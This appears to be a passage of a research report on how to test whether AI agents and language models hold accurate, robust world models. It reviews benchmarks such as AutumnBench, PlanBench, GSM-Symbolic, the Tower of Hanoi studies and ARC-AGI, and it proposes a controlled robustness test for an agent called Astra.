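Neither theorem implies that the agent's world model is symbolic. The tester supplies the list of states or causal variables. The agent contributes only its choices, from which the tester's procedure calculates the probabilities. An enormous look-up table from goals and histories to actions could make the same choices without containing any variables, and it would yield the same *P̂*. Richens and colleagues also say they proved only that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent plans with it.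 The theorems are good arguments against Brooks's hope of doing without a world model, but they are not evidence for or against the representation claim.

### Legal moves and wrong rules

The usual test of a game-playing network is much simpler than these procedures and checks only whether the network's proposed next move is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a program with no information about the board can pass this test almost every time. Its example is a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, few positions include a full column, so a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states. Although perfect next-step prediction in every possible state would prove that a model has the right rules,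 nearly perfect prediction doesn't prove that its rules are nearly right.

Their alternative relies on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about formal languages. If two histories lead to the same state, exactly the same continuations must be legal after both. If they lead to different states, some continuation must be legal after one and illegal after the other, although it may be a long one. (States that no continuation can separate count as a single state.)

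If an action in the corridor is illegal whenever its precondition fails, and the game ends when the door opens, there are six states, since the agent can be in any of three positions with or without the key. In cell 2 the legal next moves are left and right whether or not the agent has the key, so looking one move ahead can't distinguish those two states. The sequence "right, open" distinguishes them because it is legal only if the agent has the key.

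A network trained mostly on quick solutions might track the agent's position correctly but learn to permit "open" only immediately after "take, right, right". This shortcut model would get a perfect score on the usual test, because every action it permits is legal.

The new measures compare the boundary between two histories under the true rules with the boundary implied by the model's predictions. This boundary is the set of continuations that are legal after the first history but, after the second, become illegal only at their last action.

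To measure compression, a tester picks two histories that lead to the same state. The true boundary is empty, so the model scores 1 if its own boundary is empty and 0 otherwise. For example, after the agent goes left, takes the key and moves right twice, the shortcut model permits "open". If the agent then steps left and back right, it returns to the same state, but the model now forbids "open", so it scores 0 on this pair. Suppose the tester compares the shortest history for each of the six states with one that adds a step away and a step back. The model fails in the three states with the key and passes in the three without it, so its compression score is 0.5.

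To measure distinction, the tester picks histories that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's boundary that is correct under the true rules. For example, the tester can compare cell 3 with the key and cell 3 without it, using the shortest histories and continuations of up to three actions. The true boundary contains two continuations, "open" and "left, right, open". The shortcut model reproduces only "open", so its recall is 0.5 and its precision is 1.

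| World model | Compression, six states | Distinction recall, cell 3 with and without the key |
|---|---|---|
| True rules | 1 | 1 |
| Shortcut model | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Faulty function, without `and held` | 1 | 0 |

The faulty function treats histories that lead to the same state alike, so it would get a perfect score on a test that measured only compression. But it can't distinguish an agent with the key from one without it.

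### Taxis in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the measures to transformers they had trained to give directions in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions. They trained one network on the shortest routes between points from real taxi rides, another on the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks. The largest network had 1.5 billion weights, about as many as GPT-2.

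The first results looked excellent. Nearly every turn the networks predicted was legal, and probes could read the current intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of points.

The researchers then forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with another legal turn, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The Quanta Magazine article mentioned earlier describes this as blocking streets. The table gives the share of valid routes when the researchers chose the replacement turns at random.

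| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The networks trained on shortest routes had low recall partly because they had learned to avoid legal turns that waste time, and the measure counts each omitted turn as an error. This doesn't explain their poor compression scores, since two drivers at the same corner with the same destination should have the same best routes ahead of them. The detours also show that their knowledge of the streets was poor.

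The network trained on random walks is harder to interpret. It failed half of the compression tests, yet it coped when half of all turns were detours. The map that the researchers reconstructed from its routes had streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. A correct map with random errors added at the same rate looked much better, so the network's errors were not just occasional slips. An incoherent world model can evidently be good enough for a demanding task, and a tester can't tell from a low compression score which tasks will go wrong.

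The measures also separated the two versions of Othello-GPT. The network trained on random games did well, while the one trained on championship games failed to group together most openings that lead to the same board. To test chat models, Vafa and colleagues used puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to fix the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further statements were possible, resulting in a compression score of 0.21. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the method can still be used on newer models.

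### Good orbits, wrong forces

A scientist with the right theory can apply it to a new question after seeing only a few data points. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a test called the inductive-bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some patterns over others when many fit the data. The probe trains a copy of the model on a small invented task whose answers depend only on the true state, then checks how the copy extends the pattern to new cases.

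For the corridor, a tester could assign each state a label of 0 or 1 at random, give the model a few histories with their labels, and ask for the labels of other histories. After many rounds with fresh labels, two scores summarise the answers:

respecting state = Pr(same answer | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − Pr(same answer | different states)

Both matter, because a model that always answers 0 respects state perfectly but distinguishes nothing. This test measures what the network does with new information, so unlike the probes of activations described earlier, it doesn't depend on where or how the network stores the state.

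The best-known experiment concerns planets. Kepler described the shapes of their orbits, and Newton explained those orbits by a force that also accounts for much else. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data, to find the law behind its answers. The true law is

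*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* the distance between them. On five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't mention distance at all. When a simple predictor received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

That comparison is a little unfair, because the force depends on the planet's mass, which can't be worked out from its positions alone. A light planet and a heavier one can follow the same orbit around a much heavier sun. The researchers partly allowed for this by giving the transformer the force at two points on each test orbit. Since the masses don't change along an orbit, it only had to work out the effect of distance. They also tried pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and again got a wrong formula.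 The transformer had evidently learned to predict orbits without learning anything it could reuse as Newton's law.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines whether a transformer's inductive biases explain the failure. Pablo Lemos and colleagues had already done better in 2023, when they recovered the law of gravity from a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. Their result gives some support to the claim about architecture, although they built in physics rather than general machinery for symbols.

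The probe also gave poor results for Othello. A transformer trained to play the game respected the board state no better than an untrained one (0.70 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect), and it distinguished boards less well. It tended to give the same answer for different boards with the same legal moves. In the corridor, such a network would confuse an agent in cell 2 that has the key with one that doesn't.

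Yet training on Othello helped with less artificial tasks. When the researchers trained the transformers to identify which player has more discs, the one already trained on Othello was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the untrained one. This fits the earlier evidence that such networks represent the board. A network can represent the board and still not rely on it when learning a new task from only 100 examples.

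Outsiders can't retrain most frontier models, so Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller version of the test through the prompt. They gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without saying what the values represented, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. Ten values are in principle plenty, because within one orbit the force depends only on the distance to the sun, and the prompt gave the sun's position. The test is easy to repeat with current models, and a model that can run code might well fit the right curve.

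### Exploring first and answering later

The tests so far use data that someone else collected, but an agent in an unfamiliar game also has to decide what to try. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proposed a procedure that tests this too, called WorldTest, in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. The agent first explores an environment with no goal and no score, and may restart it as often as it likes. It knows what kind of question will follow but not the details. It is then given a new task, usually in an altered version of the environment, and is scored only on its behaviour in that task. The agent can use any kind of world model, and a person can take the same test.

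Their benchmark, AutumnBench, applies the procedure to 43 small grid worlds, 17 of which involve chance. Each world has three tasks:

- **Predicting hidden cells.** The agent watches a recorded series of moves with part of the picture covered, and chooses what is under the cover at the end from six options. In the corridor, it might have to infer from earlier moves whether the key is still in cell 1.
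- **Planning.** The agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without restarting.
- **Detecting a change.** One rule changes during play, and the agent has to name the first moment when something happened that the old rules forbid. If "take" suddenly worked from cell 2, that would be the moment.

The researchers tested 517 people and five models from 2025. The best of the five models, o3, scored 27.5%, and the human baseline was 90.2%. Claude Opus 4.6, which they added later, scored 39.9%.

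| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Predicting hidden cells | 44.2% |
| Planning | 55.8% |
| Detecting a change | 19.8% |

The gap is large, but the human baseline is the 80th percentile of the scores of twenty people who tried each problem, whereas each model had one attempt. Some of the planning problems are also easy, since an agent that acts at random reaches the goal 40% of the time if it has 1,000 steps. On the change task, a late answer scores at least about 0.2, however late it is, so Opus 4.6 did no better than a player who waits until long after the change and then names the latest moment.

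Even a program with the exact rules of every world scored lower than the human baseline on all three tasks. It planned at most ten steps ahead and looked for changes by acting at random. AutumnBench therefore measures both whether an agent's world model is right and how well the agent uses it, and one can't tell from a low score which of the two is at fault.

How the models explored helps to explain their low scores. People spent about an eighth of their actions on restarts and another eighth on waiting to see what would happen. Each of the five original models spent less than 7% on the two combined, and Claude Sonnet 4 never restarted in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a restart, people often repeated much of what they had just done, as one would to test a single change. The models also tended to keep a rule they had learned while exploring, even after they noticed that the test contradicted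 it. But Warrier and colleagues note that they haven't shown that restarting improves learning.

Opus 4.6 appears to be the newest model with a published AutumnBench score, and later models have scored far higher than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). A high ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't show how an agent would do on AutumnBench, because ARC-AGI-3 rewards reaching a goal quickly. An agent can win a game without learning the parts that don't affect the solution, and AutumnBench may test those parts.

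### Which tests work on a closed model?

The measures differ in how much access they need and in which errors they overlook.

| Measure | What the tester needs | What it can miss | Usable on a closed frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legality of the next move | The true rules | Errors that only show several moves later | Yes |
| Recovery from choices | A list of states and the freedom to set many goals | Rare transitions, and knowledge that the agent fails to act on | In principle, with a great many queries |
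| Compression and distinction | The true rules, and the model's probabilities or its yes-or-no answers | Which errors will matter in practice | Yes, by asking questions |
| Inductive-bias probe | A proposed set of states, and many rounds of retraining | A state that the model represents but doesn't use for new tasks | Only the version in the prompt |
| WorldTest | An environment that the tester can alter | Whether the world model or its use is at fault | Yes |

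WorldTest is the most natural choice for an agent such as Astra, because it requires only the ability to play and it includes exploration. Compression is also easy to adapt. A tester could bring an agent to the same state by two routes and ask which moves will work. Both routes would have to reveal the same rules, because otherwise the agent's answers might differ only because one route taught it something the other didn't.

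All of these measures also require the true rules, or a simulator that contains them, and these are rarely available for everyday situations. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their probe can only test for a world model that the tester has thought of. A network might represent a game using different facts from those in the rule book, and it would then score badly even if those facts were enough to play well.

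When an agent writes programs, a tester can also check the programs separately from the agent. In the maze tu93, for example, a tester could run Astra's patrol program on positions that Astra never visited, compare the results with the real game, and then put Astra in the same positions. If the program is wrong and Astra still moves correctly, Astra is relying on some other world model, which the tester can't read.

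## How well does performance hold up when the task is changed?

Recent frontier models lose little when someone disguises the words of a planning problem, whereas earlier models failed almost completely. For most other changes, the published scores come from models of 2025 or earlier. As with the detours in Manhattan, the tester changes a task and compares the scores. A system with the right world model should find the same plan in different words if only the names are new, and should change its answer exactly as the rule requires if a rule is new.

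### Disguised blocks

Blocksworld is a standard planning problem in which a hand moves blocks, one at a time, until they form the required stacks. PlanBench, a benchmark by Karthik Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues, includes a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules under misleading names. Picking up a block becomes "attack", and a block that sits on another "craves" it. Other versions use labels that mean nothing. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) replaces "on" with "pred7" and "stack" with "act3", without telling the model that anything is scrambled. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) includes a small problem in which block b2 has to end up on block b1. With the new labels, it would change like this:

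| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the goal | `(on b2 b1)` | `(pred7 b2 b1)` |
| Last step of the shortest plan | `(stack b2 b1)` | `(act3 b2 b1)` |

PlanBench has ordinary Blocksworld problems and disguised versions of them. The disguised descriptions still give every action's preconditions and effects, so a system that plans from the rules should do equally well on both. In 2023 GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and fewer than 5% of the disguised ones. A year later OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones.

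Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. Their Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. They wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains, then replaced every name with a random string. The tested models, which now include Gemini 3.1 Pro, had no tools.

| System | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random strings | Change |
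|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner | 234 | 234 | 0 |

The classical planner ignores names, so disguising them can't change its score. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score changes little, though it needed many more reasoning tokens for the disguised tasks.

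Recognising familiar problems evidently doesn't explain how well the model coped. Its reasoning shows that it often recognised a problem from the structure alone, and it might then have recalled a strategy from its training. But its total fell by only 7 tasks both in the four domains it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in the four it never did (from 141 to 134). The model can apply rules to symbols that mean nothing to it, which is close to what Marcus said a mind needs variables to do.

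### New numbers and small kiwis

In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple built GSM-Symbolic from a well-known set of school mathematics questions. They turned 100 questions into templates and generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. In one original question, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls, making 62 toys in total. The answer is 14 bouncy balls. If the known quantities were 40, 12 and 7 and the total were 75, the answer would be 16. A system that understands how the quantities relate should find both versions equally easy.

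A second test, GSM-NoOp, adds a true but irrelevant remark to a math problem. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, which makes 190. In the altered version, five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. The answer is still 190, but several models subtracted the five.

The 25 models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested generally did worse on math problems when the numbers were changed. Adding irrelevant remarks lowered accuracy far more, by up to 65%, and by 17.5 points even for o1-preview. The researchers concluded that the models were not really reasoning.

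Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with new numbers on 20 of the original models, all open-weight. Their analysis allows for the fact that some questions are harder than others in every version. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. They also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had said. They measure the arithmetic load of a question as

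load = Σ log₁₀ *n*

where the sum runs over the whole numbers in the text. The question about toys has a load of 5.1. Multiplying its four numbers by ten would raise the load to 9.1 without changing the reasoning at all. Allowing for this load accounted for half of the significant cases. In five of the eight models, the effect also disappeared when the researchers changed the format of the prompt, for example by asking for a Python function.

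This weakens the original conclusion but doesn't refute it. If new numbers made no difference, about one model in 20 would show a significant change by chance, but eight did. Długosz and colleagues didn't test the effect of irrelevant remarks, which had caused the larger drop. They also left out OpenAI's models, so we can't tell from their results how a frontier model of 2026 would do.

### Base 9 and displaced knights

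In "Reasoning or Reciting?" (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed the rules of tasks such as arithmetic and chess. In ordinary base-10 arithmetic, 27 + 62 = 89, but in base 9 the sum is 100. The units 7 and 2 make nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1, and then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again. To switch an addition program to base 9, one would need to change only one constant, the base. In the chess task, knights and bishops swap starting squares. Moving a knight from g1 to f3 is normally a legal first move, but after the swap g1 holds a bishop, which its own pawns block.

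Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on eleven tasks, each in its usual form and with its assumptions changed. GPT-4 was almost perfect at two-digit addition in base 10 and much worse in base 9. Its scores also fell on chess and most of the other tasks, though it still often did better than guessing. Wu and colleagues asked simple control questions to check that the model had understood the changes, so misreading the instructions can't be the whole explanation. They concluded that GPT-4 had some general skill but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual assumptions.

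GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model could write a program to calculate in base 9. In newer evidence from AutumnBench, Claude Opus 4.6 did badly at noticing changed rules, but that task is harder than the base 9 one because the model isn't told that anything has changed.

### Eight discs and an impossible river

The most disputed change is an increase in the size of the problem. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), also from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs to another peg, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs take 7 moves and eight take 255. The prompt included a full solution for three discs. A system that has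 the right rule should need more steps to solve the puzzle with eight discs, but not a new method.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. On every puzzle, their accuracy declined as the puzzle got larger and then collapsed to nearly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight discs. As they approached the collapse, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. The collapse came at about the same point even when the prompt spelled out the algorithm and a model only had to carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to reason.

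Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Claude Opus with most of the writing. His best point is that the Apple researchers marked models wrong for not solving River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own is present. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three.

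Lawsen's other main point concerned output limits. He quoted a model that broke off a list of moves "to avoid making this too long". At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the full list of moves for 12 discs but not 13. When he asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, several models did very well, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

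The token limit can't explain the collapse at eight discs, because 255 moves take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that the models cut their answers short. But Apple's revised paper reports that with eight discs the first wrong move typically came at around move 40, so the models were making mistakes rather than stopping early. The revision dropped the unsolvable river crossings and all towers of more than 12 discs. Shojaee and colleagues kept their conclusion, pointing out that models already failed at river crossings with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

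### Do small slips add up to a collapse?

*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) offered the statistical explanation that small independent errors add up over a long solution, as in the chains of predictions described earlier. Even with 99.99% accuracy on each move, a model would complete the 8,191 moves for 13 discs without error only 44% of the time.

This is a useful baseline, but it doesn't fit Apple's results. If slips were frequent enough to spoil most eight-disc solutions by about move 40, only about half of the 31-move solutions for five discs would be perfect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of the five-disc puzzles correctly. Larger puzzles must therefore have made each move less reliable.

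Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, explain how that could happen. They suppose that a network's attention is slightly inaccurate, that the inaccuracies accumulate over the length of the task, and that the network produces a wrong token when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate *r* and the number of directions in which errors can plausibly go. With two directions it reduces to

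accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (*rc*²))

where *c* is the length of the task. If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. A graph of these scores would look like a collapse, although the network uses the same method throughout.

They tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. It fitted most of the results very well and failed completely in one case. It also worked where the prompt supplied the algorithm, which may explain why Apple's algorithm didn't help. It doesn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles became too hard for them.

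### Corrected puzzles and running code

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time to keep any answer from being too long, but the model still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving discs back and forth in legal moves.

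When tested only on solvable river crossings, the same model succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The boat's size makes this less impressive, because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, repeating the same two trips. The hardest cases had four or five pairs and a boat for three, which leaves very few ways to succeed. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

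In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) let models write code. Their results for DeepSeek-R1 on the Tower of Hanoi show the difference between knowing the rule and carrying it out.

| How DeepSeek-R1 answered | 7 discs | 9 discs | 13 discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed the moves | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Wrote code and worked through it itself | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Wrote code, which Python ran | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

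Code did not help on Checker Jumping, in which two rows of checkers have to change places. None of the four models solved it with three checkers on each side, although the solution has only 15 moves and a simple search would find it. Unless the scoring was at fault, the programs must have been wrong. The scoring needs checking, because Song and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-R1 solved river crossings with seven or more pairs, which have no solution with the boat sizes they say they kept from Apple.

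Khan and colleagues describe a model using code to check its own plan. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes answered that solvable river crossings were impossible. With Python, it simulated its first plan for moving 20 pairs in a four-person boat, found that the plan failed, and switched to a method that worked. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, ran a faulty plan and presented the result without detecting the fault.

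The evidence in Apple's paper supports a narrower claim than its title. Reasoning models from early 2025 did make mistakes when they had to write out long solutions, even when they were given the algorithm and were well within their output limits. But the same models could write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, so these mistakes don't show that they lacked a general method for it. *LEAD* (2026) likewise notes that recent work often attributes failures on long puzzles to execution errors rather than an inability to plan. Shojaee and colleagues object that tools raise scores without improving reasoning. That is reasonable if the question is what the network can do by itself, but an agent that is free to write an executable world model doesn't have to work without tools.

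Newer models also go further before they lose track. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that, on a simple test of consecutive steps in one reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 also wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps. There seem to be no published scores on Apple's puzzles for the leading models of late 2026, but a collapse at 255 moves would now be surprising.

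### The same puzzle as text and as a picture

A system that has grasped a rule about shapes should apply it equally well whether it sees the shapes or reads a description of them. In 2025 Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues tested this with puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI-1. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each showing a grid before and after a change, and has to apply the same change to a new grid. A row written as `0 0 2 2 0` in the text version might appear in the image version as two black squares, two red ones and another black one.

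OpenAI's o3 solved about three quarters of the puzzles when given them as text, roughly as many as people did, but fewer than a third when given them as images, even with Python.

The researchers also asked for the rule in words and judged whether it was the intended one. Suppose the intended rule is "keep the largest object", but the largest object in every example is red. "Keep the red object" would also fit the examples, and might give the right answer in the test. When working from text, the models relied on such shortcuts considerably more often than people did. When working from images, the models often stated the right rule but drew the wrong grid. Scores alone therefore overstated the models' grasp of the rules with text and understated it with images.

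In a rougher comparison, *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games as puzzles about short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, though it had scored almost nothing on the official games at their launch. Seeing and reasoning about space probably accounted for part of its difficulty with the official games. But the rewritten games could not reproduce all of the spatial logic, and clearing a level is easier than clearing it efficiently.

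### Changing the games of ARC-AGI-3

No one appears to have published an agent's scores on ARC-AGI-3 games before and after a controlled change to the games' colours, controls, rules or randomness. For an agent with notes like GPT-6 Astra's, new colours should change only the labels in the notes, and swapped controls should change only the list of where to click. When a rule changes, the agent should notice that its prediction failed and repair that rule while keeping the others. If actions sometimes fail at random, it should try again before giving up a rule that has usually worked.

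The games also change, more mildly, at the end of each level. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats every new level as a new task, because the layout, the objects and the winning condition may all be different. The agent has to work out which of its findings apply to the whole game and which applied only to the previous level. In wa30, one agent cleared the first level with a theory about pushable boxes and failed the second with the same theory, much as Opus 4.7 did in ka59. Astra played nearly every level efficiently, so it must usually have handled these transitions well.

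This is good evidence that Astra can extend a world model, but weaker evidence that it can abandon one. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tells its agents that later levels "often extend earlier mechanics rather than replacing them". Success at these games is therefore little evidence of how well an agent handles reversed rules, and no evidence of how well it handles chance, since the games are deterministic.

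### How to read a drop

A drop in score is hard to interpret without the original score. When the names changed, GPT-5 solved 53 fewer planning tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20 fewer, but GPT-4.1 had solved only 20 originally, so its score fell to zero. Small differences may also be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 Blocksworld tasks with random strings and 35 with ordinary names, but this doesn't show that meaningless names help.

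A model's score may also fall because the changed task is harder for everyone, so it helps to test people on both versions. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 68.8% on its successor, ARC-AGI-2. The paper takes falls between versions as a sign of fundamental limits in combining rules. But ARC-AGI-2 was designed to be harder, and the paper's average score for people also falls, from 77% to 60%. Opus 4.6 kept 74% of its score, compared with 78% for people. The comparison is rough because the two groups of people were different, but it suggests that little of the model's fall comes from a weakness peculiar to it. The paper's argument is stronger for other systems, which lost half to two thirds of their scores.

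Martha Lewis and Mitchell found a clearer contrast in 2024. When they gave people and GPT models letter puzzles with a scrambled alphabet, people's scores stayed high while the models' scores fell. Apple's study did not include a human group. In his article for Communications of the ACM, Marcus described the collapse as a serious setback for language models, since an AI program had solved the Tower of Hanoi in 1957. He conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight discs.

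An average can also stay the same while a system becomes unreliable. Suppose two systems each attempt five puzzles in five versions. System A solves puzzles 1 to 4 in every version and never solves puzzle 5. System B gets these results:

| Puzzle | Original | Renamed | Recoloured | New numbers | Controls swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | wrong | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | right | right |
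| 3 | right | right | right | wrong | right |
| 4 | right | right | right | right | wrong |
| 5 | wrong | right | right | right | right |

Both systems score 80% on every version, so neither shows any drop. A better measure is

consistency = puzzles solved in every version / all puzzles

which is 80% for A and zero for B. System A probably has a sound model of four puzzles and none of the fifth. System B has no puzzle that it can be trusted to solve under a small change.

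Some inconsistency is ordinary randomness. A system with an independent 80% chance of success on each attempt would solve all five versions of a puzzle only 33% of the time. To allow for this, a tester can also run the original version of each puzzle five times. If B fails about one in five of those runs too, it is unreliable in general, and the renaming and recolouring did not cause its failures. If B solves the original puzzles every time but fails when the colours change, it has learned something about the colours that isn't part of the rule.

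## What would a good test of robustness look like?

A good test would change unfamiliar games in controlled ways and check separately whether an agent's written world model stays correct, whether the agent uses it, and whether the agent still wins. Nobody appears to have published such a test for GPT-6 Astra. The design below is this report's proposal and combines published methods. A group with access to Astra and a small team of game designers could run it.

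### A claim that could turn out false

ARC Prize credits Astra with turning unfamiliar environments into compact symbolic world models. A test needs a version of that claim whose parts could each fail:

1. After some play, Astra's notes or programs correctly predict the results of actions it hasn't yet tried.
2. Astra uses those notes or programs to choose its actions.
3. Its predictions and its success hold up when the game changes in stated ways.

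The testers should publish what would refute each part before they collect any data. Part 1 fails if a reader with Astra's notes predicts the game no better than a reader without them. Part 2 fails if false entries in the notes don't change Astra's moves. Part 3 fails if a change lowers Astra's success rate by at least ten percentage points but hardly affects people's. The ten-point threshold is a judgement, and someone who wanted to rely on the agent for serious work might set a lower one.

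Benchmark designers often skip this step. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About a fifth had no definition of what they measured, and nearly half of the definitions in the rest were contested. The review recommends splitting a broad ability into components and measuring each one, which is the reason for the three parts above.

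### One change at a time

Each new game would come in eight versions, the original and seven that each change one thing. The table uses the corridor with the key in place of a full game.

| Change | In the corridor | What an agent with the right world model does |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The key and the door get new shapes and colours | Follows the same plan |
| Controls | The left and right buttons trade places | Follows the same plan with different buttons |
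| Rule | The door opens only for an agent with empty hands | Leaves the key and goes straight to the door |
| Size | The corridor has 100 cells | Uses the same method for longer |
| Randomness | "Open" works 80% of the time | Tries again before giving up the rule |
| Hidden information | The agent sees only its own cell | Searches for the key and remembers where it has looked |
| Open-ended goal | There is no way to win, and every new state earns a point | Works out that the key and the door lead to more new states |

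The changed version could appear at the start of a game or, without warning, after several levels of the original. The main comparison should use the unannounced switch, because an agent that has never seen the old colours can't be misled by them. The switch also tests whether an agent can give up a rule that used to work, which the later levels of ARC-AGI-3 rarely require.

Making good games is slow. ARC Prize tried 414 candidate games on people and kept 135, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. It also used software to reject levels that a random player would win more than once in 10,000 tries, apart from some easy opening levels. Every changed version would need the same checks, plus proof that someone can finish it. If 5% of the changed games were impossible, even a perfect agent would score five points lower on them than on the originals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review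 that found similar faults in several widely used benchmarks, where 2% to 42% of the questions were invalid. The highest rate was for GSM8K, the set of school mathematics questions on which GSM-Symbolic is based.

### Scoring the model as well as the win

Testers need correct outcomes to check a model's predictions against, and ARC Prize's method of checking its games could supply them. ARC Prize's software explores a game as a graph in which each node is a state and each link is an action, and it merges histories that lead to the same state. Testers could sample states and actions from such a graph and ask the model what happens next. The sample should include states that only competent players reach and actions whose preconditions fail, since the faulty corridor function went wrong in such cases. The compression and distinction measures described earlier would use the same graph.

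If Astra has written a program, the testers can run it on these questions directly. If it has written notes instead, the testers could give them to a fresh copy of Astra that has never played the game and have it answer the questions. A second fresh copy could answer the same questions with notes from a different game. The difference between their scores estimates how much the player wrote down about the game. It doesn't measure how much the player knew, because Astra may keep the rest in its hidden reasoning.

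The testers would then edit one entry at a time in the agent's notes and predict the agent's next move, as in the corridor experiment with the two buttons. They should repeat this after the rule changes, because an agent might follow its notes while they work and ignore them once a prediction has failed. That would be sensible, but it would make the notes less useful to an overseer.

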